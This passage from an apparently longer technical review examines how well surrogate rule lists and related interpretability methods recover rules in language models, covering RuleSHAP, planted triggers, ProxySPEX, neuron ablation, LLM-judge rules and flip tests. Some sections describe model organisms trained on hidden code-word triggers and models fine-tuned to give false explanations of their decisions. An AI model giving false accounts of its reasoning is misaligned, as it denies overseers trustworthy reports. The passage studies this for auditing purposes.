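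| Non-convex | The two above, and interdisciplinary = 1, 3 or 5 | For the added condition, use convoluted language | The same five and readability |

Each trigger-output pair is one test. Each model has 3 + 5 + 6 = 14 pairs, making 70 across all models.

The names of the sets are a little misleading. The non-convex set is named for a condition met by scores of 1, 3 and 5, which have gaps between them. No single conjunction of cut-offs can describe this condition, so an ensemble needs at least two rules, for example one for a score of 2 and one for a score of 4, both with negative coefficients. But five of the six pairs in this set come from the conjunctive set, and only readability is new. Within the conjunctive set, the instruction to be subjective seems to depend on positivity alone. The results for each set therefore mix easy and hard triggers.

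### How often the planted rule came first

Sovrano scored the lists by mean reciprocal rank. A planted rule scores 1 in first place, 1/2 in second, 1/3 in third, and so on, or 0 if it falls below a chosen rank. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over all pairs. If the planted rules for three pairs appear at ranks 1, 3 and 12, the mean reciprocal rank within the top ten is (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3 = 0.44. Within the top one, it is 1/3, the share of pairs whose first rule is correct.

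Converted from averages to counts, the results at rank one are:

| Method | Single-condition (15 pairs) | Conjunctive (25) | Non-convex (30) | All (70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RuleFit | 6 | 8 | 8 | 22 |
| Sovrano's RuleSHAP | 10 | 18 | 12 | 40 |

RuleFit ranked the planted rule first in 31.4% of the 70 pairs, and RuleSHAP, Sovrano's modified version of RuleFit, did so in 57.1%. The abstract of the 2025 version gives the improvement as 94%, which seems to be the average of the five models' relative gains. The relative improvement over all 70 pairs together is 82%.

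Reading further down the list helps only a little. Within the top ten, the mean reciprocal rank is about 0.37 for RuleFit and 0.62 for RuleSHAP, barely higher than at rank one. Judging from the published scores, the planted rule was missing from RuleFit's top ten in about half of the pairs and from RuleSHAP's in somewhat more than a quarter.

The lists are also long, from 943 rules (RuleSHAP on GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 2,489 (RuleFit on GPT-4o). These counts appear to be totals over all the fits for a model, since they usually fall when Sovrano leaves out some of the outputs. If so, each fit still returned about 65 to 180 rules on average. With that many, readers would rely on the ranking to choose which rules to read, so its accuracy matters a good deal.

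The third set of instructions made the other triggers harder to find. RuleSHAP recovered 18 of the 25 conjunctive pairs. The non-convex set repeats those pairs and adds five for readability, and there RuleSHAP recovered only 12 of 30, so at most 12 of the original 25. One likely reason is that convoluted language also affects an answer's length and the model's ratings of it, so several triggers act on the same output.

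Most of RuleSHAP's lead over RuleFit comes from the outputs that the models rated themselves. In the 2026 revision, RuleFit was right on 17 of the 30 pairs where ordinary software measures the output, and RuleSHAP was right on 22 (13 and 20 in the 2025 version). The 2026 difference of five is less than a third of the overall lead of 18.

Sovrano reports that the overall difference is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.003 at rank one. The test treats the pairs as independent, but many share a trigger. For instance, all three single-condition pairs on a model depend on the same cut-off for commonality. The evidence is therefore weaker than 70 independent tests would provide.

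### How Sovrano's RuleSHAP works

RuleFit gives every input the same chance of entering a tree, and its lasso applies the same penalty per unit of coefficient to every rule. Sovrano's method uses Shapley values to favour the inputs that seem to matter, both when growing the trees and when selecting the rules.

For each input, the method computes a Shapley value for every topic and adds the average of the absolute values to their standard deviation. It then divides each sum by the total so that the 11 weights add up to 1. The calculation needs outputs for altered combinations of scores, such as the same topic with a positivity of 1. A language model can't be asked to explain such a topic, so the method uses the output for the real topic with the closest scores. The weights therefore depend on comparisons between topics that may differ in ways the 11 scores don't record.

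The boosting program, XGBoost, then draws roughly one input for each level of a tree, with a probability that depends on the input's weight. Suppose that commonality has a weight of 0.4 and positivity 0.2. A tree with two levels then has a 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 16% chance of drawing both, in either order. If all 11 inputs had equal weights, the chance would be 2/121, or 1.7%. The weights therefore make the right conjunction far more likely to be among the candidates.

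In the lasso, the penalty on a rule with coefficient a becomes

λ · |a| / ρ

where ρ is the average weight of the inputs in the rule. With the same weights, a rule about commonality alone pays 2.5λ per unit of coefficient, and a rule about commonality and positivity pays 3.3λ. A rule about an input with a weight of 0.04 pays 25λ, so it has to reduce the error ten times as fast as the commonality rule to enter the model.

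The method ranks rules by the absolute value of their coefficients, |a|, alone, because the rule score penalizes rare rules. But the lasso shrinks a rule's coefficient less if the rule's inputs have high Shapley weights, so the ranking partly reproduces those weights.

Sovrano also tested the method with parts removed:

| Version | Planted rule first (of 70) |
|---|---|
| RuleFit with XGBoost, no Shapley weights | 13 |
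| Shapley weights in the lasso only | 13 |
| Shapley weights in the trees only | 33 |
| Shapley weights in both | 40 |

Most of the improvement comes from weighting the trees. Reweighting only the lasso changes nothing, presumably because the lasso can't select a rule that no tree has produced. Doing both gains another seven pairs over weighting the trees alone and shortens the lists, for example from 3,104 to 2,316 rules for GPT-4o.

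The jump from 13 to 33 probably overstates the benefit. Sovrano describes the version without weights as RuleSHAP with all weights equal, so its trees seem to draw each input with equal probability. That version does worse than ordinary RuleFit, which found 22, so it is fairer to compare 33 with 22. None of the versions isolates the effect of ranking by coefficient alone, so we don't know how much of the improvement comes from that change.

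### Exact recovery and functional fidelity

A list can fail this test even if its top rule is nearly right. Take the trigger "common ≤ 2 and positive ≥ 3", and suppose that 30% of topics have a commonality of at most 2 and that 80% of those also meet the positivity condition. The trigger then fires on 24% of topics. The rule "common ≤ 2" fires on 30%, including all of these. Its correlation with the trigger is

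(0.24 − 0.24 × 0.30) / √(0.24 × 0.76 × 0.30 × 0.70) = 0.86

but it earns nothing for exact recovery because it lacks the condition on positivity.

The 2026 revision also measures this kind of agreement, which it calls functional fidelity, by correlating the top rule for each pair with the true trigger across the topics. The median correlation is almost the same for RuleFit (0.75) and RuleSHAP (0.76), although one method ranks the planted rule first nearly twice as often as the other. If a rule and a trigger each fire on 30% of topics, a correlation of 0.75 means that they disagree on about one topic in ten.

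Much of the gap between 22 and 40 therefore depends on which of several near-equivalent rules comes first. The positive and negative scores are close to mirror images, so a condition on one can replace a condition on the other. Shifting a cut-off by one point also produces a near-equivalent rule, since it affects only the topics with that exact score. In the 2025 version, Sovrano found that many of the failures on GPT-3.5 Turbo were rules close to the planted ones but with wrong conditions. This is probably because GPT-3.5 Turbo had the fewest topics, which leaves few cases to separate one near-equivalent from another.

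A rule with exactly the trigger's conditions would have a correlation of 1. RuleSHAP put a matching rule first in more than half of the pairs, so if every match were exact and the median correlation covered the same 70 pairs, the median would be 1. It is lower, so if the pairs are the same, some matches must be inexact. Perhaps a rule counts as a match when it describes only one part of a trigger such as "1, 3 or 5".

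The choice of measure depends on the reader's purpose. Either list can be used to predict which topics will get a one-sentence answer, but reporting that a model treats positive topics differently, or removing that behaviour, requires identifying the right conditions. In the example, the two rules differ only on the 6% of topics that are uncommon but not positive. An auditor could find out which rule holds faster by collecting more of those topics than by collecting a larger sample of ordinary ones.

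### Runs without planted rules

Sovrano also applied RuleSHAP to the five models without added instructions and read the top five rules for each output. According to these rules, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 write more simply about common topics, and the two GPT-4o models write longer answers about technical ones. All the models use more positive language for positive topics and more negative language for negative ones.

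Without planted rules there is no known answer, so Sovrano checked the rules against simple correlations. Positivity has a correlation of up to 0.3 with the sentiment of the text, and technical complexity has one of about 0.3 with its length. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to 9% of the variance, so these tendencies are real but modest. For GPT-4o mini, the list included a rule that interdisciplinary topics get less readable answers, but the correlation was only about 0.05. This is statistically significant with nearly 7,000 topics, but it corresponds to only 0.25% of the variance. Sovrano thinks this rule may be spurious.

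These checks give better evidence about the effects of single inputs than about combinations of them. For example, one of the rules makes GPT-4o more subjective about topics that are both common and not technical. Each reported correlation involves only one input, so it can't show whether the combination matters.

Whether the patterns are biases is also debatable. GPT-3.5 Turbo's text on child marriage, which describes domestic violence and poor health, has a strongly negative sentiment score (−0.78), while its text on Zumba, which describes an exercise class, has a positive one (+0.49). A writer with no slant would produce the same difference, so a rule can describe the model's output correctly without showing that the model is biased.

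### Whether the model follows the planted rule

A planted rule is a good test of an explanation only if the model follows the rule. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) checks whether models follow its rules before testing any explanation. The rules use code words in the prompt. For example, one rule requires the model to classify a medical note as urgent if it contains the word "saffron", whatever the symptoms. A model with 421 million parameters followed such rules in 0% of cases in one setting and 7% in another. All models with at least 3 billion parameters followed them in 85% to 96% of cases.

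Even the larger models did not always follow the rule as written. If the code word was "velvet", they should have ignored "velvetwood", but a model with 27 billion parameters got such cases right only 28% to 31% of the time. It followed a rule closer to "the note contains the letters 'velvet'". A surrogate that ranked this rule first would describe the model correctly but fail the test.

In Sovrano's experiment, the best evidence that a model followed the planted instruction is the distance correlation between the trigger's input and the output, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and also picks up nonlinear relationships. Under the single-condition rule, the correlation between commonality and length is 0.87 for GPT-4o mini but only 0.15 for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 may not have followed the instruction, or few topics may have fallen on one side of the cut-off. For the instruction to use convoluted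 language, the correlation with readability is 0.85 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.06 for the other version. A surrogate can't be expected to find the trigger for an instruction that has so little visible effect on the text.

The models' ratings of their own text raise the same problem. An instruction to write one sentence shortens the answer, but the model may not then rate that answer as oversimplified. The rating for slanted framing correlates strongly with measured subjectivity (0.79), and the rating for information overload correlates moderately with length (0.60). The rating for oversimplification is the least reliable, correlating only weakly with subjectivity (0.36) and the fog index (0.23). On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of planted rules that RuleSHAP ranked first rises from 0.35 to 0.66 when the ratings are excluded. In some of the failures, there may therefore have been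 no effect to recover.

### Rules acquired in training

The wrapper applies the condition in Sovrano's triggers, so the models did not learn it. In training, they learned to follow instructions about length and style, not to treat common topics differently from rare ones. RuleFit and RuleSHAP therefore have to recover an if-statement in a program, using the same scores as the program. A condition learned in training would depend on whatever the model picked up from its data, which scores from 1 to 5 might capture only roughly. The five models also date from 2023 and 2024, and their results vary too much (from 5 of 14 pairs on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 11 on GPT-4o) to simply extend to current models.

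Several studies from 2025 and 2026 train the rule into the model instead. None fits a ranked rule ensemble, but they show how well simpler surrogates recover a learned condition.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each on a different hidden decision tree. In a typical task, the model decided whether to buy a car, given ten fields such as brand, price and mileage. The tree used one to four of these fields, and the study kept only models that followed their tree in more than 95% of new cases. The rules were trained into the models because some methods could extract a rule directly from the prompt if it were written there.

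One of their surrogates sees ten random cases with the model's answers. It samples many decision trees, keeps those that fit all ten answers, and predicts by majority vote. For models with no training in explaining themselves, it did as follows:

| Fields in the hidden tree | New decisions predicted correctly | F1 for the fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 87% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 66% | 0.58 |
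| 4 | 58% | 0.45 |

(Guessing would get about half of the decisions right. F1 is 1 when the surrogate names exactly the right fields.)

Ten answers are far too few to identify a rule that uses four fields. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, but there are 210 ways to choose four fields out of ten and up to 65,536 ways to label the 16 leaves of the tree. A language model, GPT-5.1, did no better when it had to write down a rule from the same ten answers. It predicted 57% of decisions correctly for the four-field trees, with an F1 of 0.34. These results show the limits of small samples. Deep rules may still be recoverable with more data, since all the methods improved when they had up to 50 answers.

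The experiment also shows an advantage of relying on a model's behaviour rather than its explanations. Zhong and colleagues trained some of the models to give a false explanation, which named fields that the true rule did not use. When GPT-5.1 also received the model's own explanations, it predicted 82% of decisions if the explanations were truthful and 73% if they were false. The tree surrogate, which uses only the decisions, predicted between 76% and 79% of decisions throughout.

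How a rule is trained into a model also matters. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of these models in *How to train your model organism* and questioned how realistic they are. Training on one narrow task had damaged the models' general abilities, and their quality in ordinary conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's. They then trained the same rules into fresh copies with a method that compares preferred and rejected answers, and these copies kept more of their general abilities. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, tended to improve more at recovering the rule when the gain in general abilities was larger. Results from a badly damaged model may therefore be a poor guide to how well a method for recovering rules works on an ordinary one.

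A model may follow a more natural learned condition only part of the time. Wang and colleagues also trained a Llama model to choose more aggressive treatment for young patients in medical exam questions. One version chose the biased answer in about 72% of the cases where age was meant to trigger it. A surrogate for such a model can at best recover a tendency, and the remaining 28% of cases act as noise.

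Surrogates do well when they have the same form as what the model learned. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini random preferences by fine-tuning them on choices between two options. They then fitted a logistic regression to the models' new choices, and the weights it recovered had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated this with an open model and 100 fictional characters, such as a Gregor Samsa who wants a particular kind of washing machine. Each character's preference was a weighted sum of five attributes. The correlation reached 0.82 early in training and 0.92 later.

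At the earlier point, the weights the model gave when asked had a correlation of only 0.25 with those behind its choices, so the regression was a much better guide than the model's own account. This correlation later rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. However, neither experiment involves conjunctions or cut-offs, and the regression received exactly the five attributes that determined the choice. A low correlation with the intended weights could also mean that the model learned the preference imperfectly, that the regression estimated it badly, or both.

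### What the chosen inputs leave out

All of these surrogates had the right inputs because the same people chose the inputs and planted the rule. An auditor of an unfamiliar model has to guess which inputs matter. Sovrano's 11 scores, for example, do not include which of the three development goals a topic belongs to. Suppose a model wrote shorter answers about gender equality than about climate. The ensemble could not contain a rule about gender, but topics about gender may have higher controversy scores, so a rule about controversy might appear in the list as the reason for the short answers. That rule would predict fairly well and would reappear each time the ensemble was refitted.

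In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of inputs matters. They fine-tuned small language models to classify texts, for example as toxic or sarcastic, and imitated the models with simple weighted sums of yes-or-no inputs. In one version, each input recorded whether the text contained a certain word. In the other, it recorded whether the classifier's internal activity pointed towards a certain word. For one negative review, the inputs for "worse" and "amazing" were both active, although the review contained neither word.

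On five tasks, the surrogates matched the classifier's decisions as follows:

| Inputs | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 1 word from the text | 61.4% |
| 32 words from the text | 74.6% |
| 1 internal reading | 80.4% |
| 16 internal readings | 91.6% |

Both versions used the same data, classifiers and fitting procedure. A single well-chosen input did better than 32 poorly chosen ones, so selecting or ranking rules about words more effectively would not have closed the gap. Internal readings are harder to interpret, though, because an input named "worse" stands for a pattern of activity in the classifier, which may not match what people mean by the word.

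Better inputs raise fidelity, but the surrogate may still not have captured the classifier's own logic. Gao and colleagues kept the internal readings as inputs and refitted the surrogate's weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's decisions. Over six tasks, the refitted surrogate matched the classifier 88.7% of the time, against 88.8% for the one fitted to its decisions. Most of the agreement therefore arises because the classifier is usually right, so any good solution to the task will usually agree with it. The 281 texts that the classifier got wrong are a better test of whether a surrogate has captured its logic. On these, the surrogate fitted to the classifier's decisions matched it 66.2% of the time, and the refitted one 63.7%.

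Low fidelity can be a sign that a surrogate lacks an important input, but an input can also be missing when fidelity is high. For example, a code word that occurs in one prompt out of 200 affects at most 0.5% of the outputs, so a surrogate with no input for that word could still agree with the model 99.5% of the time.

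## Testing a rule by changing inputs or internal parts

In the census example, a surrogate could use marital status and still closely match a network that used household role, because the two inputs overlap. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) describes the extreme case of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. The model outputs 1 when x₂ is at least 0, and the surrogate outputs 1 when x₁ is at least 0. The surrogate has perfect fidelity, although it uses only an input that the model ignores.

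The same thing happens with yes-or-no conditions. Suppose that A and B either both hold or both fail in every recorded case, and that the model's output is 1 whenever B holds:

| | Both hold | Neither holds | Only A holds | Only B holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Surrogate: A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Surrogate: A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surrogate: A or B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

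The data contain only the first two kinds of case, so all three surrogates match the model perfectly. One case in which A and B differ is enough to decide between A and B. To also rule out "A and B" and "A or B", an analyst needs one case of each mixed kind. Ordinary data may contain very few mixed cases, but an analyst who can query the model can create them.

This matters even when real inputs agree imperfectly. Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail to build a model whose rules use race and gender to predict who will flee or reoffend. They then fitted three rule lists to its predictions. The list that could use race, gender, earlier jail terms and missed court dates had a fidelity of 98.9%. A list without race and gender reached 98.2%, and a list without any of the four inputs reached 97.3%. The other inputs can therefore replace race and gender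 almost completely.

They built these lists to mislead. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) did the same in *Fairwashing*, searching for rule lists that closely imitate an unfair model but look much fairer. A surrogate can also mislead by accident, making a model look less fair than it is. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. A surrogate for COMPAS may use race even if COMPAS does not depend on it.

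### Masking parts of a prompt

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, avoid correlated inputs by generating their own. Their method explains a model's response to one prompt at a time:

1. Divide the prompt into n parts, such as words or sentences, and make many copies of it. In each copy, keep every part with a probability of one half and replace the others with a neutral token.
2. Run the model on each copy and record a number, such as its score for "positive review" or how likely it is to give its original answer.
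3. Fit boosted trees that predict this number from which parts are present.
4. Convert the trees into a Fourier expansion, a sum with one term for each combination of parts, and keep the largest terms. These are the reported interactions. About 200 were enough to preserve the fidelity in two tasks.
5. If it lowers the cross-validated error, refit the remaining coefficients to the model's answers.

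Random masking makes the parts independent, so one word cannot stand in for another the way marital status can stand in for household role. Butler and colleagues use trees because important combinations tend to contain smaller important ones, which suits a method that adds one condition at a time. For each of the largest terms, on average more than 80% of the combinations with one part fewer were also among the largest. They measured this in only two of their four tasks, neither of which uses a large language model. Boosted trees performed poorly on artificial functions made of ten five-part interactions with no smaller ones.

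| Task | Model | Prompts | Parts per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | DistilBERT, a small text classifier | 20 | 256–512 words |
| HotpotQA, questions about several articles | Llama, at most 8 billion parameters | 50 | 64–128 sentences |
| DROP, questions about one passage | Llama, at most 8 billion parameters | 50 | 256–512 words |
| MS-COCO, matching images to captions | CLIP, an image and text encoder | 50 | 60–85 image patches and words |

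The number of queries is α·n·log₂(n), with α between 2 and 8. A 256-word review therefore takes between 4,096 and 16,384 queries. That is a lot for one explanation, but SPEX, an earlier method by the same group, needs about ten times as many to reach the same fidelity.

Butler and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of variance explained (R²) on 1,000 new masks per prompt. ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better than a lasso that gives each part a separate effect. As queries were added, ProxySPEX kept improving after the lasso had stopped, which suggests that combinations of parts account for much of the remaining variation. SPEX was competitive with the lasso only at the larger query budgets. In earlier tests, Shapley values had a negative R², so they predicted worse than a constant prediction would.

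They also used each surrogate to choose the parts whose removal should change the output most, removed those parts from the full prompt and queried the model again. Removing the parts chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by the lasso. This is useful evidence because the test starts from the full prompt, whereas the surrogate was fitted almost entirely to heavily masked prompts. With 256 words, a random mask keeps 128 on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so almost no training copy contains more than 160 words. However, the test removes parts in sets, and removing a set can have a large effect even if some of the interactions reported within it are wrong.

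A test can also change a model's internal parts. Butler and colleagues switched off 5,000 random subsets of the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions for each subset. They used a surrogate fitted to these results to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the pruned model was more accurate than one pruned with the lasso or one that used the best of 5,000 random subsets.

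### One expansion, but many rule lists

To write the Fourier expansion for two parts A and B, let a be −1 when A is present and +1 when it is masked, and define b in the same way for B. Every function of the two parts is then a constant plus multiples of a, b and their product ab:

| Function | Constant | a | b | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
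| A or B | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Exclusive-or | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

Each coefficient is the average, over all possible masks, of the function's value times the corresponding product. For exclusive-or, the function is 1 in the half of the masks where exactly one part is present. The product ab is −1 in all of those, so its coefficient is −1/2. The averages for a and b cancel, which leaves a single interaction term. "And" has two main terms and an interaction term, all of equal size. "Or" differs only in the constant and the sign of the interaction, so someone who ranks the terms by size alone could not tell the two functions apart.

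*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012) proves that the expansion is unique. With n parts there are 2ⁿ masks and 2ⁿ products (counting the constant), and no product is a weighted sum of the others, so only one set of coefficients can reproduce the model's outputs on all the masks. A rule can require a part to be present, require it to be absent or place no condition on it, so there are 3ⁿ possible rules. With two parts, there are nine rules for four outputs, which is why exclusive-or could be written as several different rule lists.

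The algorithm converts a tree starting from the leaves. At each split, it averages the expansions of the two branches, then adds half their difference times the variable for the part at that split. For example, a tree for "and" can split on A and then, if A is present, on B. The split on B has the values 0 (masked) and 1 (present), so its expansion is 1/2 − b/2. The branch where A is masked has the value 0. The average of the two branches is 1/4 − b/4, and half their difference times a is −a/4 + ab/4. The sum of these is the row for "and" in the table. A tree that splits on B first has different rules but the same expansion.

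Like the functional ANOVA, the expansion depends on the distribution of the inputs, as *A Fourier View of REINFORCE* (2018) points out. Here, the analyst's masks set that distribution. For an "and" of two parts, if each part is present half the time, the main terms and the interaction term each have a standard deviation of 0.25. If each part is present 90% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.27 for each main term and 0.09 for the interaction.

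The Fourier expansion is unique, but it can be hard to read. A rule that requires d parts takes one line in a rule list but becomes 2ᵈ − 1 equally large Fourier terms and a constant. A rule with five parts produces 31 terms of size 1/32, which are hard to recognise as one rule. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "and" and "or" terms to explain language models. In one example, a single term represents the 0.41 that "laws", "of" and "motion" together add to a model's score for the next word "acceleration". An expansion with only "and" terms is also unique, but it needs three terms for exclusive-or. Allowing "or" terms as well makes the expansion ambiguous again, because "A or B" equals A + B − (A and B).

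Even a unique expansion describes the fitted trees, which may differ from the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of ProxySPEX in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* and offer a correction. Their interaction measures are additive, so the value for the model equals the value for the trees plus the value for the trees' errors. Their method, ProxySHAP, computes the value for the trees exactly and can estimate the value for the errors from the same queries. Across 54 data sets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX. However, the correction can add more noise than it removes. For interactions among up to k of n parts, its variance can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of queries. With 256 words and three-way interactions, nᵏ⁻¹ is 65,536, four times the largest number of queries ProxySPEX would use. Thies and colleagues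 mainly recommend the correction for fewer than 30 parts.

Each expansion covers only one prompt, which is the larger limitation for someone who wants learned constraints. A term may show that the 14th and 52nd words of a review interact, but it has no meaning for another review. It also describes only whether words are present, not what they mean, so it cannot express a condition such as "the request is about weapons". A text with half its words missing is unlike almost anything people send to a model, so an interaction could be an artefact of how the model handles damaged text.

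### Switching off internal units

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, produce rules that cover many prompts, and they link each rule to a part of the model. One of their two main tasks is arithmetic with two numbers below 300. They first record which problems the model gets right. A language model then proposes properties that might separate right answers from wrong ones, such as "the first number is divisible by 3". Sovrano's RuleSHAP, used here without the lasso, combines these properties into rules that each divide the problems into two groups.

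They then search for internal units that affect the answers in either group. A unit is one number in the output of a layer's feed-forward network, and switching it off means replacing it with its average value. Testing tens of thousands of units one at a time would take too long, so they switch off a large set together. If they can be confident that fewer than 20% of answers change in each group of problems, they discard the set. Otherwise they split it in two and test each half. In one layer of Qwen2 7B, a model from Alibaba, switching off a set of 475 units left at most 1% of previously correct answers correct. Switching off one half of the set left more than 80% correct, while switching off the other half left at most 1%. Further splitting traced most of the damage to a single unit. Switching off that unit alone left at most 3% correct.

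Finally, RuleSHAP fits a rule for each unit that predicts which answers change when that unit is switched off. For Qwen2 7B, which got 71.8% of the problems right, the search found 135 units. For 114 of them, the rule's predictions correlated at 0.70 or higher with the actual changes on new problems. For every correct answer, switching off at least one of the units made it wrong, and for 72.8% of the wrong answers, switching off at least one made it right. A user would not know which unit to switch off for a given error, so the second figure does not show that the method can repair that share of errors.

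Sovrano and colleagues tested whether the starting rules matter by repeating the search with rules learned from shuffled labels. Over both tasks and three models, the number of units with an accurate rule fell from 399 to 124. Groups based on the model's internal states, with no rules, gave 342 such units. Realistic starting rules therefore help, but most of the benefit is available without them.

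Compared with exhaustive testing, the search found 97% of the strongest units using about 2% of the computation, but only 66% of all units that passed the threshold. It did much worse on units that turn wrong answers into right ones, finding 11 of 168 in Qwen2 7B. The results also depend on how units are switched off. Replacing a unit's value with one it had actually taken, close to its average, reduced the number of units with a rule from 135 to 50.

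These experiments verify that a unit is necessary for certain answers and that a rule predicts which ones, but not that the model checks the rule's condition. The rule is a surrogate fitted to the changes that follow when the unit is off, so correlated properties can still replace each other. For instance, problems with a large first number also tend to have a large sum, and a rule could use either. Finding that the loss of a unit ruins 97% of answers also reveals little about any particular condition, although the unit need not be essential to everything the model does. Only nine of the 135 arithmetic units were also among the 120 that the search found for Qwen2 7B's second task, which concerned harmful answers.

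### Rules for models that judge text

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from language models that decide whether a text is harmful. For each text, a second language model suggests concepts for and against the decision. LIME removes words at random and fits a simple model to the results to identify which words influenced the decision. A third model then drops any concept that these words do not support. For a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking, the result is roughly "harmful because of cutting off heads, despite the culinary context".

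A second algorithm, GloVE, merges similar concepts from many texts under a common label. A checking program estimates whether each concept implies a proposed label, and GloVE chooses the label that the most concepts imply. Most of the resulting global rules consist of a reason for the decision and a list of opposing considerations.

Gajcin and colleagues tested the rules on seven data sets and two judges, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard. They compared GloVE with GELPE, which fits a decision tree to important words. For Granite Guardian, GloVE's rules agreed with 71% to 98% of decisions and GELPE's with 22% to 71%. For Llama Guard, agreement was 57% to 97% for GloVE and 61% to 99% for GELPE, and GELPE's was higher on five of the seven sets. On three sets, though, GELPE's F1 was below 0.3 while GloVE's was between 0.66 and 0.70, so much of GELPE's agreement there probably came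 from matching the more common decision. Some of the highest scores for both methods are weak evidence about the quality of the rules. SimpleSafetyTests, for example, consists of harmful requests, so a rule that labeled everything harmful would also do well.

Changing the texts gives more information. When Gajcin and colleagues surrounded texts from OpenAI's moderation data with unrelated material, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of the rules rose by 4. The researchers count the rules' result as robustness, which would be an advantage if the rules replaced Granite Guardian. But the rules failed as a description of Granite Guardian because they did not reproduce its sensitivity to irrelevant text.

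The verification steps check whether influential words support a concept and whether the concept fits under its label. Removing the label check lowered agreement on six of the seven sets for Granite Guardian, in one case from 88% to 5%, but for Llama Guard it raised agreement on two sets and lowered it on three. LIME removes words, but no step adds or removes a whole concept and then reruns the judge. Gajcin and colleagues nonetheless say they verify that concepts are sufficient to flip the judge's decision.

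### The flip test

The most direct way to check a highly ranked rule is to change its conditions and query the original model. Suppose a surrogate predicts 2 + 4(A and B), so it gives 6 when both conditions hold and 2 otherwise. The analyst takes a case in which both hold, then changes A alone, B alone and finally both, keeping everything else the same. The interaction is the output with both conditions, minus the two outputs with one condition, plus the output with neither. Several kinds of model could have led to the same surrogate:

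| What the output depends on | Both hold | A flipped | B flipped | Both flipped | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together (the surrogate's prediction) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A alone | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| A and B, each adding 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A or B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Another input, C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If A, B and C always agree in the recorded data, the surrogate has perfect fidelity to all five models. Flipping only A would not distinguish the first two models. Flipping A and B only one at a time would suggest that neither matters in the "or" model, and flipping them only together would produce the same change in the first four models.

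The analyst should predict the effect of a change from the whole surrogate rather than from the coefficient of the rule under test, because one change can switch off several rules. In the Boston house-price model, for example, reducing a large house in clean air to six rooms switches off both the higher-ranked rule and its near-duplicate. The analyst should also take some cases where the rule does not fire and change the inputs so that it does, because the model may respond differently in those cases.

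Testing a numerical cut-off takes more than two values. If a rule applies to people "older than 65", changing the age from 90 to 30 would alter the output of any model with a steady age effect, even one with no threshold. Trying ages such as 60, 64, 66 and 70 shows whether the output jumps at 65. The analyst should report results for unrealistic combinations, such as an unmarried "husband", separately.

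Flipping a condition in a text input means rewriting the text. Gajcin and colleagues give the example of a judge that labels "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" harmful because it asks about making a weapon, despite the video game context. Flipping one or both of these conditions gives three other versions, which could ask how to build a weapon, how to build a house in Minecraft, and how to build a house. Rewriting also changes the length and wording, so each version needs a few paraphrases that keep both conditions the same. If the paraphrases change the judge's score as much as the flips do, the test is inconclusive.

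Because the model's answers vary randomly, each version needs to be queried repeatedly. The effect of a single flip is the difference between two answers, while the interaction combines four. If each answer varies independently with variance σ², the estimated effect of a single flip has variance 2σ² and the estimated interaction has variance 4σ². Estimating the interaction as precisely as a single flip therefore takes twice as many repetitions of each version.

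An analyst cannot change whether some conditions hold. For example, they cannot make air pollution a rarer topic. To test a rule like those Sovrano planted, they have to compare different topics with similar scores on everything else, and they could again credit the wrong input.

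## What people learn, and mislearn, from reading the rules

People who know a subject can also check a rule by judging whether it makes sense. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) asked doctors to do this with rules from RuleFit. Their study is the best evidence for the value of reading rules, because the doctors' answers exposed errors in the data that accuracy tests had missed. In other experiments, readers drew false conclusions from rules that closely imitated a model.

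### Doctors and intensive-care rules

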